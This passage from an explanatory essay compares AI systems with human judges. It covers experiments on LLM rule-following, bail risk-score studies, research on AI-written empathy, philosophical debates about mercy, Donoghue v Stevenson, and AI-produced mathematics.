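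Not all LLMs follow the law perfectly, since GPT-4.1 did no better than the judges. A score of 50% is hard to interpret, because a model could get it without determining which test applied. If half the cases were in each state, a model that always chose the law of the place of the accident would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong.

The judges' 52% also has several possible explanations. They followed the law more often in Wyoming than in South Dakota, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been ambiguous, because the Wyoming rule always led to the law of the place of the accident and the South Dakota standard to the law of the parties' home state. Judges who simply preferred the law of the place of the accident would therefore seem to follow rules more often than standards.

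Posner and Saran counted every departure from the expected answer as an error. Computertrends reports their caveat that judges have some latitude when applying a standard, so a seemingly inconsistent decision may be a deliberate attempt to avoid an unjust result. The caveat is less relevant to Wyoming, where a rule determined the answer and some judges still did not apply it.

### Is strict rule-following a strength?

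Consistency matters in law because people in the same position should get the same answer, and because lawyers who can predict that answer can advise their clients without going to court. GPT-5 decided the accident case more consistently than the judges did.

Posner is less impressed, because the law students also followed the rules strictly. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. He draws on legal realism, an early 20th-century American school of thought which held that judges respond to social context and the likely consequences of a ruling as well as to rules. On this view, it is a strength that human judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. Posner and Saran concede that whether the model was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions of legal philosophy that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

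The experiments do not show that the judges' departures from the law were wise, because the researchers measured whether decisions followed the law, not whether they were fairer. Sympathy for one party did not explain the departures in the accident case, and UChicago News reports that the judges occasionally made errors of fact or law. The data record a departure the same way whether the judge misread the rule or rejected it on principle.

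Applying a rule strictly also need not produce a harsh result. Suppose the tenant's arrears come to 1,805, five more than the threshold, because of a bank charge. A judge who dismissed the claim because five is a trivial sum would be disregarding the rule, but a judge could follow the law and still spare the tenant by finding that the arrears meet the threshold and then suspending the order. A model that always follows the law could do the same, since the law permits suspension. Neither experiment tested how well a model would choose between suspending the order and refusing to do so, because both measured responses to precedent or to legal tests with an expected answer.

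Posner traces the models' formalism partly to their training texts. Published rulings give the official legal reasons for a decision, which may differ from the judge's actual reasons. A model trained on them learns how judges justify decisions rather than how they reach them. The French account adds that developers' safeguards, which favour following the law, may be another cause. A model that learns only the official reasons may miss practical wisdom that judges leave unstated. A court might still prefer such a model if the unstated reasons include prejudice, although prejudice can also affect which decisions judges reach and publish.

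### A difference in kind or only in results

Some legal scholars reject such comparisons because they think machines and judges do different things even when they reach the same result. One version of this argument makes three claims. First, LLMs process language statistically and do not understand the physical and social situations it describes. Second, judges, at least in continental European systems, start from a general norm and apply it to the case, whereas a model starts from patterns in many earlier texts. Third, a judge who cannot justify a result in terms the law accepts must choose another, but a model can produce a justification that played no part in producing its answer. On this view, the difference is one of kind, so more data and computing power will not remove it.

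The argument was made when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, were new. It combines claims about performance with claims about inner workings, and only the claims about performance can become outdated. One of its claims is that AI fails to derive a general rule and evaluate a case by it. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results in the accident case, where the right answer changed with the legal test. The objection that GPT-5 only imitated the application of a rule does not concern the quality of its decisions if the imitation gives the right answer in every version of the case.

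The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defended the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. In his proposed test, a program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same tasks, and experts assess the work without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For judges, Volokh treated the persuasiveness of the written opinion as the main measure of quality. Defenders of this view add that nobody can directly observe how a human judge reasons either.

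The results of such a test depend heavily on who grades it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three LLMs on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored between 70 and 74 points in the multiple-choice part, while the examiners expected more than 90%. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% when it could consult legal sources. Its written ruling was the best of the three and looked the most like a real one, but earned only 37 out of 100 points because its legal analysis was deeply flawed. The examiners worried that such "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. When another LLM did the grading, its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks.

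GPT-4.1 was also one of the two weakest models in the accident case, so its exam result is a poor guide to what newer models can do. The warning about graders applies to any model. Assessors who judge a ruling by its persuasiveness can pass a fluent one with bad law unless they know the law and check it.

Some tests avoid expert grading by comparing a model with the average judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that the sentences LLMs proposed were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. It concludes that, with suitable prompts, LLMs can make more accurate sentencing decisions than human judges.

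An invented example shows why this conclusion needs caution. Five judges give the same defendant 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. The average sentence is 12 months, and the judges are typically 3.6 months away from it. A model that proposes 14 months is two months away, so it seems more accurate than the typical judge. If the judges differ because of mood and habit, the average may be the best estimate of the right sentence. But if only the judge who gave 6 months noticed that the defendant had acted under threat, and 6 months is therefore right, the model is further off than three of the five judges. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and treats the average as a conservative benchmark. Closeness to the average is good evidence of consistency, but it doesn't rule out an error that most judges share.

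### What judges notice and what distracts them

Courts have to choose between programs and the judges they employ, though critics often compare programs with an ideal judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a framework for comparing programs with actual judges in criminal cases, where judges must predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. A program's prediction is f(X), where X is recorded data such as age and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts that the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, which includes cues that carry little or no information and influences such as fatigue. The functions f and g also differ, because judges and programs can weigh the same information differently.

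In the eviction case, U might include the tenant's explanation at the hearing that her doctors expect her back at work within a month. Noise might include the tenant's nervous manner, or the fact that her case comes last on a long day. A judge who hears the parties in person is exposed to both, so her advantage over a program depends on whether she can tell them apart.

Much of the evidence on human judgement is unflattering. In experiments with written cases, judges and jurors showed anchoring (letting a number they had seen earlier pull their estimate towards it), hindsight bias and neglect of base rates. Asylum decisions vary enormously from judge to judge, even where courts assign cases at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to decide the next case the other way after a run of similar decisions. Wills adds that the order of the evidence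 can influence even professional judges.

Judges also use less information than they say they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants. US federal courts claim to weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether a trademark would confuse consumers, but only two seem to affect the outcome: how similar the marks are and how closely related the goods are. Such shortcuts can be surprisingly accurate, but they weaken the argument that reasons separate judges from machines, because a ruling that discusses thirteen factors gives a misleading account of a decision that depended on two.

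Differences between judges are not always mistakes. Like a lower threshold for flags, greater strictness means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and two judges who agree about the risk can reasonably disagree about which error is worse. But political leanings can also distort how judges evaluate evidence and precedents, and it is impossible to tell from the decisions alone whether judges differ because of this distortion or because of a reasonable disagreement.

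### How accurate are risk scores?

Risk scores give the best-documented comparison because later events show whether a prediction was right. Most scores in use come from older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Researchers usually measure the scores' accuracy with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

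In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, six pretrial instruments had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. Values for sentencing instruments ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and from 0.42 to 0.82 across all studies. At an AUC of 0.70, if one person has the predicted outcome and another does not, the instrument ranks them in the wrong order three times in ten.

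Even these figures depend on imperfect records, because researchers usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending. This measure misses unreported crimes and partly reflects where the police are active. Few studies check whether the scores are well calibrated.

A score can also treat groups differently even though it works equally well for them by one measure. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the tool labels 60% of those who reoffend as dangerous, and 60% of the people it labels dangerous do reoffend. It therefore labels 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. In group A, 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend are wrongly labelled, or 40%. In group B, it is 8 of 80, or 10%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can equalise all three percentages except in highly unusual circumstances. A person, not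 the formula, has to decide which inequality is more acceptable.

In the best-known comparison with judges, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases. Their data lacked outcomes for jailed defendants, because a court finds out whether a defendant would have absconded or reoffended only if it releases him. If judges jailed some defendants for good reasons that the data omit, it would be a mistake to assume that those defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records.

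Kleinberg and colleagues handled this in three steps, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. They chose bail because the law required judges deciding it to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so other aims of punishment would not confuse the comparison. They then used the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, and how those people behave indicates how similar defendants before strict judges would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers simulated outcomes under several assumptions about what the judges might have known.

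The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In the simulations, using the model's ranking either reduced crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

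A model trained to imitate the judges also outperformed them. It reproduced their usual response to the recorded facts without the variation from case to case. If that variation had mostly reflected insight into individual defendants, removing it should have made the decisions worse. In these cases, inconsistency apparently harmed the judges' decisions more than the information only they could see improved them.

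Later research is more mixed. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions where such mistakes occurred led to better results, but replacing all their decisions had ambiguous effects that depended on policy preferences. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a much simpler score built from nine factors. It made more errors than judges working alone, and its cash bail recommendations were unnecessarily harsh. An advanced model's gains in a simulation are therefore weak evidence of how well the score a particular court uses will perform, and judges often override these scores anyway.

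Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges were much less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct especially well. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but it helped only the stronger judges. The sample included only 62 judges, so the finding is suggestive.

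None of these studies tests judgement about an open standard, because bail decisions under such a law depend on a prediction that can be checked against later events. In sentencing, a judge also considers what punishment the offence deserves, so even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not determine the sentence. A housing court could check after a year whether the tenant had kept up her instalments, but the year's events would not show whether two reminders in ten days had given her a reasonable opportunity to pay.

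## Empathy and mercy

The judge must decide whether two reminders in ten days gave the tenant a reasonable opportunity to pay, which depends partly on what those ten days were like for her. The judge has to imagine whether someone in a hospital bed could open her post, reach her bank or ask the landlord for more time. Lord Sumption's objection that AI cannot empathise with human beings seems to apply here, but empathy has several components, and a machine could lack some and still have the one the judge needs.

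### Understanding, sharing and caring

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) distinguish three components of empathy in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. *Cognitive empathy* is recognising what another person thinks or feels, *emotional empathy* is sharing the feeling, and *motivational empathy* is wanting to improve the person's wellbeing. A judge with cognitive empathy realises that a tenant is afraid of losing her flat. A judge with emotional empathy feels some of that fear, and one with motivational empathy wants to relieve it.

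People can have one component of empathy without the others. A landlord who wants to frighten the tenant into leaving may understand her fear very well. A judge may care about her but misjudge her situation and order instalments that nobody could afford on sick pay. Acting on empathy is a further step. A judge can understand the tenant, feel for her and want to help, and still have to evict her if the law requires it.

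To decide whether the tenant had a reasonable opportunity to pay, the judge mainly needs cognitive empathy. She has to understand what the tenant could do from hospital, but she does not have to share the tenant's distress. Concern for the tenant matters more when the judge decides whether to use her discretion to suspend the order.

Judges also think parties need more from them than a correct result. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes interviews that Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen conducted with twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One judge said the job includes noticing when logic leads in the wrong direction and finding "a practical, humane result". Others spoke of dignity, and of the catharsis of a trial that lets the losing side understand why it lost. The interviews show how senior judges see their work, but not whether losing parties experience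 it that way.

### How people rate AI-written empathy

LLMs are good at writing text that readers find empathetic. Festor and colleagues collected 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a possible breakup. They told some participants that the texts were by a human and others that they were by an AI, regardless of the truth, and told a third group nothing about the author. On a five-point scale, the 641 participants in this first experiment rated the AI texts 4.08 for detecting the friend's emotional state and the human texts 3.56. The AI texts also scored higher for wanting to engage with the friend (4.23 against 3.92). The two sets did not differ significantly in how much the author seemed to share the friend's experience.

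The label made no significant difference in that experiment, but it may have been too easy to miss. Nearly a third of participants could not recall their instructions afterwards, and the researchers excluded them. A second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. The AI texts again did better overall, but participants who believed an AI wrote them gave lower ratings for quality and emotional empathy. The average rating for emotional empathy was 3.08 with the AI label and 3.41 with the human label.

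Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a clearer effect of the AI label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described their own emotional situations and received AI-written responses, some of which the researchers attributed to a human. Participants rated the supposedly human responses as more empathic and supportive, but gave lower ratings if they suspected, unprompted, that the human had used AI. The labelling effect came mainly from responses that emphasised shared feeling and care. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, also found that disclosing AI authorship generally made a text seem less caring and less trustworthy. How much less depended on what readers knew about AI and how much human effort they could still see.

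When people can choose who responds to them, they modestly prefer humans. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as a father's sudden death, and to pick a truthfully labelled response from a human or an AI. In the first three of four studies, they picked the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI responses as more empathetic. The gap was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the second study, where student assistants had written the human responses. It shrank to about 0.2 in the third, which used human responses selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis workers, so much of the AI's apparent advantage depends on which humans it is compared with.

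These experiments are only indirect evidence about courts, because they used supportive messages and none of them tested people who had just lost a case. A tenant who reads "I understand how hard this must be" in an eviction order may find it insulting, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The ratings also measure how a text comes across, and a system can produce a sentence that sounds understanding without taking into account that the reminders arrived while the tenant was in hospital.

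The findings on labels matter most where courts do not disclose their use of AI. Most of the Brazilian judges in the 2026 survey never disclose it. If one of them lets an LLM write a compassionate passage, the tenant may take it for the judge's own concern. If she later learns or suspects that an LLM wrote it, the studies by Rubin and colleagues suggest that the passage will lose some of its value. If the court discloses its AI use from the start, the passage loses that value sooner, but the court does not deceive her.

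### Bloom's objection

Empathy might also make decisions worse. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that emotional empathy works like a spotlight, directing our attention to one person and away from others. He says we feel it most readily for people who are close to us, attractive or similar to us. One of his examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants learned about a gravely ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim.

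A courtroom can have the same effect. The tenant describes her illness in person, while the landlord may send a lawyer. If the landlord is a retired man who pays for his care with the rent, the judge may never picture his situation. A judge who once struggled to pay rent may also feel more for this tenant than for one whose troubles are unfamiliar to her.

Unequal treatment by judges is well known. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* gives the example of a judge who punishes black men more severely than white women. Bloom's argument would predict such a gap, but so would stereotypes about who is dangerous, so the gap alone does not show that selective empathy causes it. The effect of sympathy on judges is also uncertain, since Posner and Saran's two experiments gave conflicting results.

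One reply is that the objection does not apply to cognitive empathy. Bloom accepts that people need to understand each other, and he recommends compassion, by which he means concern for others without sharing their feelings. A judge could agree with him entirely and still need to know what a patient can do from a hospital bed. The reply answers only part of the objection, because people also find it easier to imagine lives that resemble their own.

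Defenders of empathy add that people have some control over it. Wenger and colleagues build on research that treats empathy as motivated, meaning that people weigh its benefits and drawbacks before they empathize. If that is right, judges can deliberately empathize with someone they otherwise would not. Court procedure helps by making the judge hear both sides. A judge could also routinely describe the case from the landlord's position before she decides whether to suspend the order.

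Suppressing her feelings also probably does not make a judge fairer, since they may draw her attention to facts she would otherwise overlook. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld an instruction telling jurors not to be swayed by mere sympathy when deciding on a death sentence. A dissenting justice defended sympathy and mercy but described them as "undeniably emotional". In *Compassion*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls this defense weak, apologetic and unlikely to persuade anyone.

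Festor and colleagues report the suggestion, which they trace to Bloom, that simulated empathy could be an advantage if it avoided the limits and biases of human empathy. A machine does not tire of hearing about illness, and it has no neighbours or relatives to favour. But if it responds to how well a tenant describes her troubles, it will favour articulate tenants, even though it feels nothing for any of them. Courts would have to test for this by giving it well-written and badly written accounts of the same facts.

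### Equity, deserved leniency and mercy

Empathy can lead a judge to spare someone for different reasons, only some of which are merciful. Four versions of the eviction case illustrate the differences.

| What the judge finds | Why she spares the tenant | Type of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Both reminders arrived while the tenant was in hospital | She had no reasonable opportunity to pay, so the claim fails | Deserved leniency under the law as it stands |
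| The law requires only "two written reminders", and the landlord sent two to the empty flat | The legislators assumed that tenants would be able to read them | Equity |
| The tenant received the reminders, spent the money on a holiday and then fell ill | Losing her home while ill would be an excessive hardship | Mercy |
| The same, but the judge is indifferent to her illness | The town has no emergency housing left | Leniency for the town's benefit |

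*Equity* in this sense comes from Aristotle. When a rule that is sound overall gives the wrong result in a particular case, equity corrects the result to fit the rule's purpose. Tasioulas (2003) explains in *Mercy* that this correction still aims at justice, because the person did not deserve the strict legal result. Equity can in principle also make a penalty harsher, but criminal courts use it mainly to reduce penalties because people should be able to know in advance what punishment they risk.

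Mercy goes beyond equity. The Roman philosopher Seneca described it as stopping short of "what could deservedly be imposed". He was writing for his pupil, the emperor Nero, and Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) notes that he begins by appealing to the ruler's interests, arguing that people will honour and obey a merciful emperor but plot against a cruel one. On Tasioulas's account, mercy requires concern for the wrongdoer's plight, so an emperor who is lenient only to be popular is not merciful. Nor are governments that release prisoners to relieve overcrowding or reward informers with shorter sentences.

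Philosophers also disagree about the grounds for mercy. Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, combined the Greek and Roman ideas. Tasioulas quotes her as saying that mercy considers features of an offender's life that partly extenuate the fault, even though the person meets the law's standard of accountability. He finds this too narrow because it covers a brutal childhood or a desperate situation, but not serious illness or sincere repentance after the offence. The illness of the tenant who fell ill after her holiday would therefore be a ground for mercy on his view, but not on Nussbaum's.

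### The puzzle of mercy

If the tenant deserves leniency, justice already requires it, and calling it mercy adds nothing. If she does not deserve it, a lenient judge departs from justice and treats her better than others who behaved the same way. Bell (2008) describes this dilemma in *Uncompromising Mercy*, writing that mercy "either undermines or collapses into justice". The medieval theologian Anselm raised the problem earlier when he asked how God could be both just and merciful.

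In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), a dialogue with the philosopher Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy stated a secular version of the conflict between justice and mercy. He argued that tempering justice means departing from it, which is an injustice. Injustice is a vice, so mercy seems to be one too, a product of "morally dangerous sentimentality". In a review of the book, Doe explains that Murphy challenged a tendency in Christian theology to overvalue mercy, while Hampton defended mercy with qualifications.

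One way to reconcile mercy with justice is to compare it to forgiving a debt. A creditor can forgive a debtor in need without injustice because she gives up only what is hers. The comparison fits a landlord who waives overdue rent, but not a criminal judge, who has a duty to punish and no private claim to give up. The philosopher Ross Harrison added that the state must justify its decisions to everyone they affect, which in his view leaves no room for official mercy.

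H. Scott Hestevold suggested that an offence can deserve a range of penalties. In *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (2013), Markosian gives the example of a thief whose crime carries a sentence of 5 to 10 years. A judge moved by compassion chooses 5. If every sentence in the range is deserved, she is both just and merciful. Markosian objects that choosing 5 would still seem merciful if the thief deserved exactly 10. Tasioulas objects that mercy sometimes calls for no punishment at all, so the range would have to include no punishment, and justice would then require very little.

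Tasioulas himself replies that justice and mercy are separate values that can conflict. Justice depends on how serious the wrong was, while mercy takes into account the offender's character and life. He imagines a father who breaks the law by not fitting smoke detectors and loses his whole family in a fire. The father deserves punishment, but Tasioulas thinks that the purpose of punishment is to communicate condemnation, and that a man already overwhelmed by remorse does not need it communicated in full. A lighter sentence can therefore fall short of justice and still be right all things considered. Someone who thinks that desert alone determines the right punishment will reject this, because the father's grief does not make his offence less serious.

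This reply also answers much of the complaint about like cases. If grave illness is a reason for mercy, it is a reason for everyone who is gravely ill, and a judge can apply it consistently. Menashe (2021), in *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless*, likewise argues that mercy is compatible with a judge's duty of impartiality. Where neither justice nor mercy clearly outweighs the other, the result depends on which judge hears the case, so some inequality remains. Tasioulas suggests that legal rules could govern such decisions, although they would force some judges to act against their conscience. Mercy also becomes easier to write into software as such rules work better.

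### Individual consideration and mandatory sentences

The conflict between equal treatment and individual treatment is especially sharp in American death penalty law. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down existing death sentences, largely because juries imposed them erratically. North Carolina responded by making the death penalty mandatory for first-degree murder. James Woodson was sentenced to death under this law. He had waited in a car during a robbery in which an accomplice killed a cashier, and he said the accomplice had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along.

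In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death sentence by five votes to four. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens objected that the law treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and left no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors", a phrase that covers both mercy and deserved leniency. Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the court held that a state may not stop the sentencer from considering anything a defendant offers about his character, record or offence as a reason to spare his life.

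Justice Scalia concluded in 1990 that the demands for consistency and individual consideration contradict each other, because a jury free to spare anyone for any reason cannot also be consistent. He proposed abandoning the requirement of individual consideration. In 1994 Justice Blackmun agreed that the demands conflict, but concluded that the death penalty itself was unconstitutional. Neither persuaded the court, which still requires both.

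The reasoning in *Woodson* counts against inflexible rules, whether a person or a program applies them. Human jurors convicted Woodson and a human judge sentenced him, but neither could let the alleged threats affect the penalty. A judge bound by a mandatory sentence has no more room for mercy than a program that looks up the penalty in a table. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to extend the requirement of individualized sentencing to a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. It later made an exception for people who commit murder before they turn 18. Mandatory sentences can also shift discretion to prosecutors, who can still spare a defendant by choosing a lesser charge.

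Juries also have less room for mercy than they once did. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to restore their power, complains that American courts quickly exclude prospective jurors who favour acquittals based on conscience, and forbid jurors to consider the punishment. An AI system that took account of everything a defendant offered would in one respect come closer to what *Woodson* requires than a human judge who has to impose a fixed sentence. But the justices in that case did not have to decide whether processing evidence about a person amounts to considering him as an individual.

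### Could a machine be merciful?

Some people think a machine cannot be merciful because it feels nothing. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat reports the law professor Frank Pasquale's view that AI cannot feel and so cannot appreciate the gravity of sentencing. On Markosian's analysis, mercy requires compassion, so a system without feelings could not be merciful, however lenient its decisions. Other philosophers require only an intention to benefit the person, though whether AI systems have intentions is also disputed.

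This objection is about what AI is capable of, but how much it matters in practice depends on what the court owes the tenant. If the court owes her only a lenient result, she can keep her flat without anyone feeling compassion for her. A judge who suspends every order out of habit is not merciful in Markosian's sense either. If the court also owes her someone's concern, an unfeeling system cannot provide it, and imitating concern in the reasons for the decision would mislead her.

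Another objection, also about capability, is that an AI system has no access to what nobody recorded. This is a matter of degree, since a judge who decides on the papers has the same problem, and a system could receive a transcript of what the tenant says in court. More data would not solve the problem entirely, because, as Tasioulas points out, a merciful judge often has to guess whether an offender has truly repented, and acts partly on hope and trust. He also thinks that the state should not use its power to pry too far into people's minds. A court that collected intimate information so that its software could assess whether mercy was warranted would harm the people it wanted to help.

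The remaining objection is that a machine has no authority to forgo what the law permits, and improving the machine would not give it that authority. Tasioulas notes that only those who may inflict a punishment, or have a say in it, can show mercy. A passer-by who feels deeply for the tenant cannot suspend the order, and a judge can do so only because the legislature gave her the power. The legislature could give a system a similar power, for example to cancel a first late-payment fee. Whether it should do so for evictions or prison sentences is a separate question.

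In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle, because it depends on judges who could themselves face judgement. A UConn School of Law notice about a later lecture by Brennan-Marquez, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the milder claim that mercy will be "far harder" to automate than justice, since legal rules cannot fully explain it.

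*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) disagrees and divides mercy into two kinds. "Justice mercy" responds to factors such as unusually harsh suffering, which a court can consider when calculating the proportionate sentence. Programmers can write it as a rule. "Pure mercy" departs from justice and is unpredictable, so a system would mainly have to learn it from past decisions.

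Leniency can be written as a rule, but it may then stop being mercy. Suppose the system suspends every eviction order against a tenant who was in hospital when the claim began. The legislators who wrote the rule may have acted out of compassion, but the system only carries out their decision. The tenant can demand the suspension as her right, so granting it is a matter of justice. In England, the Crown for centuries used its prerogative of mercy to spare people who had killed by accident, because the law of murder did not distinguish them from intentional killers. A law that drew this distinction would give them the same protection as a right, without an act of mercy.

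Learning pure mercy from past decisions has a different problem. If judges suspended the order for 30 of 100 tenants with identical recorded facts, for reasons the records omit, a model that predicts the most likely decision would refuse all 100. It would match the judges in 70 cases, but no tenant would receive mercy. A system that spared 30 tenants at random would keep the rate, but on average only 9 of them would be tenants the judges had spared. If the judges had good reasons, the random system would miss most of the tenants who should have been spared. It would be fairer than the judges, though, if they had merely preferred tenants who reminded them of themselves.

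### What the tenant needs

A tenant who missed reminders because she was in hospital needs someone to compare the dates in the hospital letter with the dates of the reminders, rather than to show her mercy. A judge's compassion will not help her if the judge never sees the letter. Software may compare the dates more reliably than a tired judge.

The tenant who took the holiday does need mercy. If the judge suspends the order on condition that the tenant pays 100 a month on top of her rent, the landlord will wait 21 months to get the full 2,100. The judge is being generous with the landlord's money, which she may do only because the law made his right to evict subject to suspension. She should therefore find out whether he can manage without the money for that long, which requires empathy with him as well.

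Software could prepare this decision by estimating what the tenant can afford and listing the conditions other courts have set. It could also decide by rule, perhaps more consistently than judges do. But a rule covers only the reasons its drafters thought of. The tenant might have taken the holiday to see her dying father, and the rule's exceptions might not cover that. Tasioulas doubts that offenders have a right to mercy, but he thinks they have a right to present a case for it. A similar right would do little for this tenant unless whoever decides reads her explanation and has the power to act on it. An LLM could read the explanation, but it could act on it only if the legislature gave it that power.

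## Creativity: new arguments and new law

A judge who shows mercy spares one tenant without changing the law. Occasionally a judge does change the law, which helps or harms everyone in the same position. Many lawyers think machines must fail at this, because a system trained on past decisions can only repeat them.

Legal creativity is usually modest. The landlord's lawyer can *extend* the invented precedent about the travelling tenant by analogy to the tenant in hospital. The tenant's lawyer can *distinguish* it by arguing that a traveller, unlike the tenant in hospital, can ask a friend to open her post before she leaves. A higher court can *overrule* it by declaring it wrong. Someone may also find a new argument, for instance that a landlord who knows his tenant is in hospital must contact her there.

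### The snail in the ginger beer

*Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) is the standard British example of a court making a large change to the law. In August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a dark glass bottle at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She said that a decomposed snail came out of the bottle after she had drunk some, and that she fell ill. She had no contract with the café, because her friend had paid, so she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, with whom she also had no contract.

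Most earlier decisions were against her:

| Case | What happened | Result for the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842) | A mail coach broke and injured its driver. The defendant had promised the Postmaster General, not the driver, to keep it in repair | Lost |
| *George v Skivington* (1869) | A hair wash injured a woman whose husband had bought it from the chemist who made it | Won, but later judges doubted the decision |
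| *Mullen v Barr* (1929) | Families sued a manufacturer over dead mice in ginger beer | Lost |

Courts made exceptions for goods that are dangerous in themselves, such as guns, and for dangers the maker knew about, but neither exception covered ginger beer. A Scottish appeal court had decided *Mullen*, a case with almost the same facts, only weeks before Donoghue sued. A model trained on these decisions would have predicted that she would lose. At first it would have been right, because the same court followed *Mullen* and rejected her claim in 1930.

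In 1932 the House of Lords, then the highest court for Scottish civil cases, reversed that decision by three votes to two. Lord Atkin held that we must take reasonable care not to injure our "neighbours", meaning anyone so closely affected by our acts that we ought to have them in mind. He drew on the parable of the Good Samaritan and treated *Winterbottom* as a case about contractual duties. Lord Buckmaster dissented, asking, "If one step, why not fifty?" He thought that if the maker of a drink owed this duty to strangers, the builder of a house might owe it too.

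Lord Atkin built on earlier ideas. An English judge had proposed a similar principle in 1883, and in 1916 New York's highest court had held a car manufacturer liable to a man who bought his car from a dealer. An LLM with access to these sources might have predicted that Donoghue would lose, but if her lawyer had asked it for the best argument on her side, it might also have produced something like the one that won. Whether an LLM repeats the past therefore depends partly on what people ask it to do.

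*Donoghue* also makes novel arguments look better than they generally are, because lawyers have forgotten most of the ones that deserved to fail. They remember *Donoghue* because later courts built the modern law of negligence on it.

### Can AI produce anything new?

Mathematics tests novelty better than law does, because a model cannot copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost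 of more than $220,000.

The count quickly rose to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which includes solutions from outside its own tests. Many of the solutions came from a release that OpenAI had announced that month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that an unreleased model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

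Some of these claims may be wrong. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that only 42% of the results came with a complete proof that software could check, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of the others could contain errors. A day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied (Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*).

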